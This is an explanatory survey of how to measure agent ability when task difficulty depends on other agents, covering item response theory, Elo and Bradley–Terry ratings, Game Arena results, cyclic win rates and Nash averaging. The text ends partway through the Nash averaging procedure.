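# Evaluating agents when task difficulty depends on the behaviour of other agents

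## Why is difficulty hard to define when other agents take part?

In research on testing, an agent is any system that observes, acts and receives a result, such as a chess program, a language model, a schoolchild, or a dolphin choosing the panel with fewer dots. Evaluators measure agents by setting them tasks and recording how often they succeed. To interpret the results, they need some idea of how hard the tasks were, since scoring 60% on hard questions can show more ability than scoring 90% on easy ones.

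Many tasks involve other agents, such as an opponent in chess, the other side in a negotiation, or the other cooks in a shared kitchen. The difficulty of such a task depends partly on who these agents are and what they do, so a raw score reflects both the tested agent's ability and the other agents' behaviour. Researchers in psychometrics (the science of mental testing), game theory and AI evaluation have all worked on separating the two.

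### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The standard psychometric tool for fixed tasks is item response theory. It gives each test-taker a number for ability and each question, or item, a number for difficulty. In its simplest form only the gap between the two numbers matters:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic curve. An agent whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Its success rate rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and to 88% if it is two units higher. The logit of success, which is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), equals ability minus difficulty.

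The scale has no natural zero, because adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose a zero point. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) sets the average ability of the agents to zero.

*CWE-bench* (2026) applies this model to AI agents on 250 computer-security tasks. For the task of median difficulty, the model predicts a 77% success rate for the top tier of agents (which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lower tier. In logits, the top tier's ability is about 1.2 above that task's difficulty, and the lower tier's is about 0.3 below it. Sixty-six tasks have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so the model gives that agent less than a 50% chance of success on each.

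*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), an analysis of 25 popular benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for AI models), rejects measuring a task's difficulty by its failure rate alone, because that ignores which agents failed. If half of a weak group fails one task and half of a strong group fails another, both tasks have a failure rate of 50%, but the second is harder. With the simple formula above, though, correcting for the agents' ability changes the order of tasks only if different agents attempted different ones. In *CWE-bench*, every agent tried every task four times, and the model adds a common scale but ranks the agents' fitted abilities in the same order as their plain averages.

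More elaborate versions of item response theory can also change the order of the agents. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, treat the plain average and item response theory as rival theories of what capability is. If each item has its own "discrimination", a number for how sharply it separates stronger from weaker agents, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates, depending on which items they missed.

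All these difficulties come from the results of some group of test-takers. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) notes that psychometricians usually compute an item's difficulty from earlier results in the same population, without a theory of why the item is hard.

### Difficulty as a property of the task

The other classical idea is to look for difficulty in the task itself, or rather in its solution. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, starts from policies, a policy being the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Take every policy that does the task well enough. The difficulty is then the length in bits of the shortest one or, in a version that also counts running time, the smallest value of

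length + log₂(number of computation steps).

That sum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps a search takes. There are about 2^L programs of length L, so running each of them for S steps takes about 2^L × S steps. A task whose best policy is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 30 bits.

The dot-panel test has no definite difficulty until someone decides what score counts as "well enough". Biologists have given the test to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals, and many of these studies set the pass mark at 80%. Hernández-Orallo describes a program that can reach that mark without counting the dots. It throws 100 random points at each panel and picks the panel where fewer of them land on a dot, and it is right about 87% of the time. With ten points per panel it is right 75% of the time, and with a single point 57.5%. To reach 99%, it would need far more points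 or a different method.

Difficulty is even harder to define for a single question, because it depends on the algorithm used to answer it. Dividing 13528 by 13528 looks easier than dividing 1252 by 626 only to someone who knows that any nonzero number divided by itself is 1. A general division procedure may well need more steps for the first division than for the second.

Such a measure would still be useful in practice, because results from a population cannot show how hard a question is if nobody has solved it yet. Hernández-Orallo (2026) makes this point about tests for future AI systems in *Artificiality's First Exam*. His new test consists of sequences to continue, and it uses a small language model as the machine that runs candidate solutions and scores their difficulty in bits. Over 51 items and twelve other models, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, which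 is strong for a measure computed without the answers of the models under test. The scores do depend on the machine, however. When a smaller model from the same family did the scoring, only 32 items passed the procedure's checks, and many received higher difficulty scores.

Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, argues that no measure of this kind can be valid for every agent. He points out that any difficulty number could be squared or exponentiated and would rank the tasks just as well, which is true but only a minor problem. He also gives a counterexample from a simulation in which twelve equally able agents distributed themselves over three problems and voted on the answers. The problems had nominal difficulties of 3, 5 and 6, and a single agent without specialisation would solve them 73%, 62% and 58% of the time. When Halmes made nine of the agents specialists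 in the hardest problem and the other three specialists in the middle one, the group solved the nominally easiest problem 83.9% of the time, the middle one 85.25% and the nominally hardest one 87.0%, reversing the order of difficulty.

The reversal follows from the specialisation that Halmes built in, but one contrived case is enough to refute a claim about every agent. It does not show how often such reversals happen in practice. Hernández-Orallo's correlation suggests that a task-side measure can order items quite well for language models, perhaps because they learn from much the same text. Difficulty for people matches difficulty for AI agents less closely. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, 76.3% of the tasks rated "hard" for humans were also hard for AI agents, but so were 44.4% of those rated "easy". For example, a person can close a moving pop-up window without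 thinking about it, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots cannot do so reliably.

### Adding the other agents

The tasks discussed so far stay the same from one test-taker to the next. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes a task with several agents as an environment with slots. Noughts and crosses has two slots, and the paper's example of robot football has ten. A line-up is the list of agents that fill the slots, and it must be complete before anyone can play. What each agent receives depends on the actions of all of them, so replacing one agent gives the others a new problem even though the rules stay the same.

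Whether abler company makes the problem harder depends on how the rewards are tied together. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VS-Bench*, a test for models that handle both images and text, give the usual division:

- In a cooperative, or common-payoff, task all agents receive identical rewards. Examples are the card game Hanabi and the kitchen game Overcooked.
- In a competitive, or zero-sum, task the rewards add up to zero, as in two-player poker or Pong, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.
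- A mixed-motive task is one where the rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo note that intelligent teammates make a task easier, while intelligent opponents make it harder. Even a zero-sum game allows cooperation once there are three players, because two of them can team up against the third. For mixed-motive tasks, there seems to be no general rule. If the other party is a skilled negotiator, they may find a deal that suits both sides, or they may take most of the money.

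*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a circular problem in testing social intelligence, by which it means the ability to perform well among other agents. The difficulty of a game depends on the opponent's intelligence as well as the game's complexity, so an evaluator must know how intelligent the opponent is to know how hard the test is. Measuring the opponent's intelligence means testing it in games against further opponents whose intelligence is also unknown. Using unintelligent opponents does not avoid the problem, since even agents that moved at random made the task harder for learning programs in the paper's experiments.

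Fixed tests have the same circularity. Item response theory infers abilities from difficulties and difficulties from abilities, so it estimates both at once. Rating systems such as Elo do much the same for players. But a test question can be reused unchanged ten years later, while most opponents change because people learn and companies replace their models. A frozen copy of a program is an exception. The results are also only relative. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues observe that randomly chosen opponents would allow a comparison between two agents but would not yield a universal scale.

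### Equal ability, different problems

Even if we knew every opponent's ability, we could not work out the difficulty of a match from ability alone, because difficulty also depends on how the opponent plays. For example, two chess players may win equally often, one through early attacks and the other through long endgames. A third player who is bad at endgames has a harder time against the second.

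If the opponent's ability replaces difficulty in the logistic formula, two opponents of equal ability must be equally hard for every agent to beat. If an agent beats one of them 70% of the time and the other 30%, over enough games to rule out luck, the gap must come from the opponents' behaviour rather than their ability.

The result of a match can depend heavily on how two fixed policies interact. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) reports a round of matches between fourteen game-playing programs. On one map, coacAI lost all ten games against workerRushAI from the first seat and won all ten from the second, although neither program had become more capable. The swing is probably less impressive than it looks, because most of these programs are deterministic and each set of ten games may be one game repeated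 ten times.

*Agent Island* (2026) found a similar effect in a game where language models vote on the finalists. Models tended to favour finalists from their own provider, so a finalist's chances depend on who is voting as well as on how well it played. The benchmark's scoring leaves out these matchup effects, although according to the paper they are probably not negligible.

He, Zhou and Sap (2026) report a less clear-cut case in *SocialGym*, a collection of 22 social games for language models. GPT-5-mini was one of the two best models overall, but in the bargaining game it accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens. This makes it an easy opponent for anyone who bargains hard. We could describe this as GPT-5-mini's behaviour, or we could say that it is bad at bargaining. The second reading keeps the idea of ability but requires many more numbers, because GPT-5-mini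 then has a separate ability for each game.

### Two agents in two pools

An invented example shows how the mix of opponents affects an agent's score. Agent A beats weak opponents 95% of the time and strong ones 20% of the time. Agent B beats weak opponents 80% of the time and strong ones 40% of the time. Both play in one pool where 80% of the opponents are weak and another where only 20% are.

| | Against weak | Against strong | Average, 80% weak | Average, 20% weak |
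|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Agent B | 80% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.48 |

A's average in the first pool is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, and the other three averages are calculated the same way. A has the higher average in the first pool and B in the second, although neither agent has changed. Their averages are equal when four in seven opponents are weak.

Each average is correct for its own pool. A is the better choice for playing against beginners, and B for entering a tournament of experts. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore make the pool part of the definition of social intelligence. They give each possible line-up of other agents a weight, and an agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across those line-ups. The other agents and their weights form the reference population, and changing it changes the score. In the evaluation by He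 and colleagues, each pair of models meets about equally often, which makes the ten models comparable with one another, but choosing those ten is still a choice of reference population.

A change of pool alone could not reverse the order of A and B if each agent had a single strength and the logistic formula held. The stronger agent would have the better chance against every opponent, and so the higher average in any pool that both faced. Scores would still vary with the pool, so it would still be a mistake to compare A's score in one pool with B's in another, but the order within a shared pool would stay the same. The figures for A and B do not fit that formula. If all the weak opponents are alike, and all the strong ones are too, then A drops about 4.3 logits between weak and strong opponents and B only 1.8, so no single number can express how much harder the strong opponents are.

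## How do rating systems separate an agent's strength from its opponents'?

Rating systems assume that a single number, the rating, can describe an agent's strength, and that the difference between two agents' ratings predicts which will win. The best-known system, Elo, began in chess, and many language model leaderboards now use a version of it. If this assumption holds, an agent gets much the same rating whether its opponents were strong or weak, because the calculation accounts for their strength.

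### From odds to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply along any chain of agents. If A beats B at odds of 3:1 (three wins for every loss) and B beats C at 2:1, then A beats C at 6:1, or about 86% of the time. Because the odds multiply, their logarithms, called logits, add.

It follows that each agent has one strength. Choose any agent as a reference, and write θ_A for the logit of A beating it. The reference beats B with a logit of −θ_B. Going from A to the reference and on to B, the two logits add up to θ_A − θ_B. Turning that back into a probability gives

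P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This is the simplest formula of item response theory, which psychometricians call the Rasch model, with the opponent's strength in place of the question's difficulty. Each agent's rating now measures both its own ability and the difficulty it presents to everyone else. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) notes that the chess and Rasch formulas differ only in scaling. In *AGI-Elo*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this link by treating each test case as a player. An AI model "plays" the test case and loses more points for failing an easy one than a hard one.

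Elo ratings are the same strengths in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

One logit is about 174 Elo points.

| Rating gap | Odds | Expected wins for the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8:1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2:1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10:1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100:1 | 99% |

The 400 is a convention, and not everyone follows it. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for data-analysis agents, lets the evaluator choose how large a lead corresponds to 10:1 odds. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) keeps the 400 but uses powers of e instead of powers of 10, so a 400-point lead means only a 73% chance of winning. To convert a rating gap into a win rate, a reader has to check which formula the leaderboard used.

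### Updating after each game

Chess organisations need new ratings as games come in. Elo's rule compares a player's actual score S (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) with the expected score E from the formula, and moves the rating by a fraction of the difference:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

When a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1400, the stronger player's expected score is 0.76. With K = 20, a win adds 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points to the stronger player's rating and a defeat subtracts 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the ratings are right, the stronger player wins 76% of the time, so the small gains and large losses cancel out on average.

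The log-likelihood of a result measures how well the strengths predicted it, and its slope with respect to the player's own strength is S − E. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that each update under this rule is therefore a small step towards ratings that fit the results better, and K is the size of the step. With a large K, ratings follow changes in skill quickly but fluctuate more. The later Glicko system, which Sun and colleagues build on, also records how uncertain each rating is and changes the uncertain ones more.

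Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. If two players start level and win one game each, with K = 20, whoever won the second game ends about 1.2 points ahead. Giving recent games extra weight makes sense for people, who improve and decline, but it only adds noise to the rating of a frozen program.

### Fitting all the games at once

An evaluator with the whole record of games can choose the strengths that make all the results most likely. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that compares AI answers to questions about the scientific literature, does this with an ordinary logistic regression. At the best fit, S − E sums to zero over each agent's games, so the agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

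In an invented tournament, X beats Y in 15 of 20 games, and Y beats Z in 15 of 20. A fourth agent, W, plays only Z and also wins 15 of 20. Each result implies odds of 3:1, or a rating gap of 191 points, so X is rated 191 points above Y and 382 above Z, while W is level with Y. X and W have both won 75% of their games, but X gets the higher rating because its opponent was stronger. The ratings also predict that X would beat Z 90% of the time, although the two have never played each other.

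Many systems count a draw as half a win and half a loss. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates language models from judges' verdicts, treats ties this way. The formula then gives an expected score rather than a probability of winning. Over 100 games, an expected score of 76% could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Frequent draws also shrink the gaps between ratings. According to Lewis, the best chess engines would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so organisers start their games from unbalanced positions to find out which is better.

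Moving first can also be an advantage. Evaluators can correct for it by adding a constant to the first mover's logit and estimating that constant along with the strengths, or by having the two agents in each pair move first equally often.

An agent that has won every game has no finite best-fitting strength, because a higher strength always makes its record more likely. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which has artifacts built by AI models compete, handles this with a prior that ratings are spread around 1000 with a standard deviation of 800. The prior has little effect on the ratings of agents with many mixed results.

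Evaluators usually compute confidence intervals by resampling the games. *DSArena* draws comparisons at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fits the ratings again. It does this 500 times and uses the middle 95% of the new ratings as the interval. The interval reflects luck in the sample of comparisons, and it can be narrow even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the agents badly.

### Zeros, pools and anchors

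Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, as with abilities and difficulties in item response theory, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits separate ratings for each judge and set of contestants, and warns that ratings from different sets "cannot simply be subtracted".

If two chess clubs have never played each other, we can't tell from their games which club is stronger, because adding 500 points to the rating of every member of one club wouldn't make any recorded result less likely. Statistical software may still rank both clubs in a single list. With a prior assumption like *ArtifactArena*'s, each club's average rating would be exactly 1000, whatever its real level, so the comparison between the clubs would come entirely from the assumption. A few games between the clubs would connect the two scales, and more games would connect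 them more precisely.

Ratings from different dates raise the same difficulty. Each Elo update takes points from one player and gives them to the other. If beginners enter at 1500, improve and win points from established players, the established players' ratings fall even if they play as well as before. To compare ratings from two dates, an evaluator needs an anchor, which is an agent that has played both the old and new opponents without changing how it plays. A frozen copy of a program can serve as the anchor if the software around it stays the same.

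### The same order against every opponent

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one agent is half a logit stronger than another, its log-odds of winning are 0.5 higher against every opponent. The order of two agents therefore can't reverse between two pools of opponents the way it does for agents A and B in the invented example. If it does reverse, over enough games to rule out luck, the model is wrong for those agents.

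Fitting ratings to either pool alone would not show that the ranking depends on the opponents. When two agents face the same opponents equally often, the one with the higher total score always gets the higher rating. A would get the higher rating in one pool and B in the other, and with enough games both intervals would be narrow.

The Elo model can be tested by comparing results from more than one pairing. In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) calculated the rating gap between the strongest and weakest of a set of game programs, first by adding up the gaps between neighbours in the ranking and then directly from games between the top and bottom programs. The two figures should agree if the model holds, but they differed in the experiments.

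A model that is wrong in this way may still rank agents well. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for ranking agents from a limited number of results. Elo was consistently reliable in practice despite its known theoretical failures, but a newer method did significantly better on real data from Atari games. Many of the tests used artificial data consisting of noisy versions of one true ranking. This probably favours Elo, which assumes that such a ranking exists.

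### Kaggle Game Arena

In Game Arena, a large current example, Google DeepMind and Kaggle let language models play games against each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which played 147,015 episodes of ten games. An episode is one complete match, which in poker means 100 hands.

Five of the games are board games with no hidden information: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. The others are poker, a bargaining game, Dark Hex (a version of the board game Hex with hidden stones), and two team games, Word Association and Coin Game, in which each team is two copies of the same model.

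Letting every pair play its full quota would have taken 384,200 episodes and cost about $3.8 million. An automatic scheduler reduced this to 147,015 episodes, at about $1.4 million, by favouring games between closely matched agents, which give more information than mismatches. The information in one game is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, so a game at 10:1 odds gives a third as much information as an even one.

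The scheduler treats each game separately. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results so far and calculates, for each pair, a confidence q that it has put the two models in the right order. Up to q = 0.95 the pair keeps its full target T, usually 20 episodes in each seating order. Above that, the target falls to

T × (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05

With a target of 100 and a confidence of 0.98, x is 0.6 and the new target is 78. In practice, pairs within 40 points of each other used 95.6% of their quota, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

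Plomecka and colleagues checked the scheduler against an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 games. The scheduler needed 1,462 of those games on average and ranked 98.9% of model pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly. It did not make the ratings themselves more accurate. Their typical error was 36 points, against 34 for the even spread.

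Moving first can be a large advantage. In Four in a Row the first player can force a win, and in Dark Hex the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games, which between equal players would amount to an advantage of about 80 rating points. To deal with this, the platform can have the same two agents play twice from the same random starting conditions, swapping seats for the second game.

The overall ranking comes from one Bradley–Terry fit across all ten games. Poker had 29,932 episodes and chess only 8,838, so an unweighted fit would give poker more than three times the influence of chess. Plomecka and colleagues therefore divide the weight of each episode by the number of episodes in its game, so every game counts equally. They also tried six other ways of combining the games, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time.

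| Language model | Rating | 95% interval | Expected score of Gemini 4 Carbon against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2 to 431.6 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3 to 368.1 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6 to 363.5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1 to 320.8 | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5 to 290.1 | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna (last) | 77.8 | 69.4 to 86.0 | 88% |

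Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead is well outside the intervals, but it means an expected score of only about 59% against the runner-up. The lead is also a poor guide to any single game. Based on the separate ratings for each game, Carbon's expected score against Gemini 4 Argon is 83% in chess and 3% in Dots and Boxes. Carbon ranks first in six of the nine games it has played and last of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes.

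Two models with nearly the same rating can differ just as much in which games they win. In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. In direct matches, Opus 5 won 54 of 68 episodes across the four board games other than chess, but it lost all eight games of chess and lost at poker by 118 to 82.

Because the models' strengths differ between games, the overall rating also depends on who has played whom, and how often. Plomecka and colleagues found this in a simulation that removed each model in turn and had the scheduler re-enter it as a newcomer. The three leading models ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings, and almost none of the drop was due to luck. The simulated scheduler stopped most lopsided pairings after two episodes, whereas the real one had played about seven, and the larger share of close matches pulled the newcomer's rating towards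 the middle. That drop is as large as Carbon's lead and several times the half-width of its interval. Because the three leaders dropped by similar amounts, their order may well be more reliable than the gaps between their ratings.

The release also shows how anchoring works. The pool grew from 23 models to 39 between the earlier release and this one, and eight of the original models got a new harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Plomecka and colleagues kept the average rating of the 15 unchanged models fixed. Under the earlier rule, which set the weakest model to zero, every rating would be 77.8 points lower. GPT-5.5's rating would then have dropped from 310.6 to 205.8 even though the model had not changed.

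Even with the anchor, GPT-5.5 fell by 27 points, more than its intervals can explain. If a single strength were enough to describe each model, new opponents should not have moved GPT-5.5 that far relative to the other unchanged models. The order of the unchanged models was more stable, with only two of their 105 pairs swapping places. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models with a new harness, rose by 101 points, so the ratings evidently measure a model and its harness together.

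Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking assumes one transitive strength across all games, so that the models fall into a single order, and that it weights all games equally even if some test much the same skills. They say the ratings depend on the pool of models, the choice of games, the filtering rules and the episodes played.

### What an Elo point measures

Even where the Bradley–Terry model fits well, it is unclear what a rating gap measures beyond wins. In 2026 this question became part of a wider argument about how to chart AI progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* raises it for ordinary test scores. A model that solves half of a set of mathematics problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores do not show how much better.

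Lewis explains an advantage of ratings by writing strengths as odds. With γ = exp(θ), A beats B at odds of γ_A to γ_B. This puts γ on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and gives "twice as much" a definite meaning. An agent with γ = 0 loses to everyone, and doubling γ doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Doubling γ adds about 120 points on the Elo scale. Elo's zero is arbitrary, so a rating of 2800 is not meaningfully twice a rating of 1400.

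However, twice the odds of winning does not necessarily mean twice the ability. Lewis imagines Alice and Bob applying for the same jobs, with Alice 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can only detect differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Ratings based on job offers would put Alice far ahead in the first case and nearly equal to Bob in the second, although her productivity is the same in both.

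Match length has a similar effect. If A wins 52% of single rounds against B, the gap between them is 14 points. If they play 101 rounds and count only the overall winner, A wins about 66% of the matches and the gap grows to 112 points, even though neither player has become better or worse.

This makes it hard to compare rating gaps across games. Game Arena's chess ratings span 1,648 points and its bargaining ratings span 317, but this doesn't mean that the models differ five times as much in chess ability as in bargaining ability. Draws could account for part of the difference, since 12 of the 22 bargaining episodes between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ended in a tie.

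The span of ratings also depends on which players are in the pool. Cauwet and colleagues define the depth of a game as the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time, a rating gap of about 70 points. They estimate a depth of at least 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 4 for backgammon and 1 for poker. They then show that the figure is meaningless unless the set of players is restricted. For example, one could invent a huge family of Go players who each use their first stones to write a number on the board and resign if the opponent has written a lower one. Their ratings would span an enormous range even though none of them had any skill at Go.

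The shape of a progress chart also depends on the choice of unit. If the best rating rises by 120 points a year, a chart in Elo points shows a straight line, while a chart in odds shows a quantity that doubles every year. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* likewise treats the length of the tasks that AI models can complete as the exponential of an Elo rating. Lewis thinks neither chart can be said to show the true growth of ability.

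Epoch AI, a research group, still draws conclusions from intervals. Its capability index combines many benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI accepts that this scale is arbitrary but treats a change in the slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. Lewis objects that the spacing between models comes from the curve Epoch AI assumes between capability and score, and that a quite different curve fits the data about equally well.

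The evidence is better for games, because strong and weak players sometimes play each other. Chess ratings originally assumed a normal distribution, and Lewis notes that the logistic curve replaced it because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Suppose A beats B 91% of the time and B beats C 91% of the time. The logistic curve gives C about a 1% chance against A, and the normal curve about 0.4%. Enough games between A and C can show which estimate is closer.

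In some published rating systems, the same rating lead gives different chances of winning at different levels of play. In figures from the European Go database that Cauwet and colleagues cite, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 400 points among weak players, 200 around the lowest master grades and 100 among strong masters. On a true Elo scale, it would correspond to 191 points at every level.

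## What can be measured when agents beat each other in cycles?

Agents form a cycle when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. The simplest example is three rock–paper–scissors programs, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same Elo rating. Equal ratings predict an even match in every pairing, although the result of every match is certain.

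Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, explain why ratings don't show the cycle. Fitted ratings reproduce each agent's total number of wins, but many different win-rate matrices (tables of how often each agent beats each other agent) have the same totals. Three programs that moved at random would get the same ratings as the three agents in the cycle.

### Splitting the win-rate matrix

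Balduzzi and colleagues split the matrix of win rates into a transitive part, which ratings can explain, and a cyclic part, which they can't. They first turn each win rate into a logit, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 1.4. An agent's rating is its average logit against every agent in the matrix, counting 0 for a match against itself. The transitive part of two agents' result is the difference between their ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest of the logit.

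In an invented example, A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, but C beats A 55% of the time. The ratings are 0.4 for A, 0 for B and −0.4 for C.

| Pairing | Win rate | Logit | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B against C | 80% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C against A | 55% | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

The ratings alone predict that A will beat C 69% of the time, but C usually wins. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the games brings the ratings slightly closer together but still wrongly favours A. No other ratings would fix this, because each agent's cyclic parts cancel out. A, for example, does better than its rating predicts against B and worse by the same amount against C.

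One rating per agent can reproduce every win rate in the table only if the logits around the loop sum to zero for every three agents. Here the sum is 1.4 + 1.4 + 0.2 = 3.0, so ratings cannot explain these three agents' results.

The name "cyclic part" is a little misleading, since it can be large even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The order is clear, but under the Bradley–Terry model the odds of A beating B and B beating C, each 1.5:1, multiply to 2.25:1, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes such games as transitive but not additive, and shows that Elo has limits in them as well as in cyclic games.

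### Multidimensional Elo

To predict individual matches, an evaluator can put the cyclic part back. In its simplest form, the multidimensional Elo of Balduzzi and colleagues gives each agent a rating r and two further numbers, x and y:

logit of i beating j = r_i − r_j + (x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j)

Swapping the two agents reverses the sign of the bracket, as it should. The numbers x and y can be read as an agent's position on a map. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1.07, the bracket equals 1.0 for A against B, B against C and C against A, and the formula reproduces all three win rates in the table. A larger pool may need more pairs of numbers per agent.

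Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on published results for eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three of the programs formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo using its value network (which estimates who is winning), a version using its policy network (which suggests moves), and an older program called Zen.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
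|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. A model with more parameters will nearly always fit a table more closely, so the smaller errors are weaker evidence for the model than the correct favourites are.

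The extra numbers improve predictions but do not produce a ranking, so we can't use x and y to determine which of the three Go programs is best. *On the Limitations of Elo* proposes a similar extension and acknowledges that its scores are harder to interpret when the game isn't transitive.

### Where in the skill range cycles occur

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) argues that in games people play for enjoyment, the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles is greatest at middling skill and small near the best and worst play. If height stands for skill and width for this variety, the game is shaped like a spinning top.

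They prove that long cycles exist in such games, using programs much like the number-writing Go players in the previous section. Each program uses its early moves to signal an identification number. Both programs then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle. Noughts and crosses allows 47 such programs, and Go allows a cycle of at least 2^1000. Nobody plays like this, so the proof is weak evidence of how often real opponents form cycles.

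The experiments are more informative. For most of their games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents, including some that tried to lose, by running standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds. They then sorted the agents into layers. The top layer holds the agents in a mixture that no agent can beat on average. They removed those agents, found the next layer the same way, and repeated this until no agents were left. A large layer means many agents that counter one another.

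In the real games, the layers were largest in the middle of the skill range. In Blotto, a game-theory model of dividing forces between battlefields, the layers kept growing towards the top. Some cycles survive even among the best players of real games. Even in Go on a 3×3 board, the strongest layers contained more than one agent.

*JiangJun* (2023) found the same bulge in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the largest layers between about 40% and 60% of the way up the Elo range. Part of the bulge may arise because most people have middling ratings, so there are more players to fill the layers at that level. On this evidence, a single rating is probably safer for comparing the best agents in an ordinary board game than for comparing average ones.

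### The clone problem

Cycles also make ratings depend on how many copies of each agent are in the pool. With one rock, one paper and one scissors, each agent averages half a point per game against the others. If someone enters a second rock, paper beats two of its three opponents, so its average rises to 2/3. Each rock wins one game, loses one and draws with the other rock, so it stays at 1/2. Scissors loses to both rocks and drops to 1/3. Paper now ranks first, although no new strategy has been added.

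Elo ratings change in the same way. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and all three have a rating of 0. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating to −63 and raises B's to +63.

Benchmarks with fixed tasks have the same weakness. In another of their examples, agents A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 points over three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task, at which C is best, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which moves C from last place to first.

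If the Bradley–Terry model described the agents perfectly, extra copies of an agent would do no harm. Real pools contain near-copies because companies release several versions of the same model. A developer could also deliberately enter many copies of an agent that its own model beats.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a score that ignores copies, which they call Nash averaging:

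1. Make a table with the logit of each agent beating each other agent.
2. Imagine two evaluators who each secretly pick an agent. The first evaluator's payoff is the logit of their agent beating the other's, and the second evaluator's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign. Both may pick at random, with any weights they like.
3. Find a set of weights that no choice by the other evaluator can beat on average. If both evaluators use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing. If there are several such sets, take the most even one (technically, the one with maximum entropy). There is always exactly one.
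4. Score each agent by its average logit against an opponent drawn with those weights.
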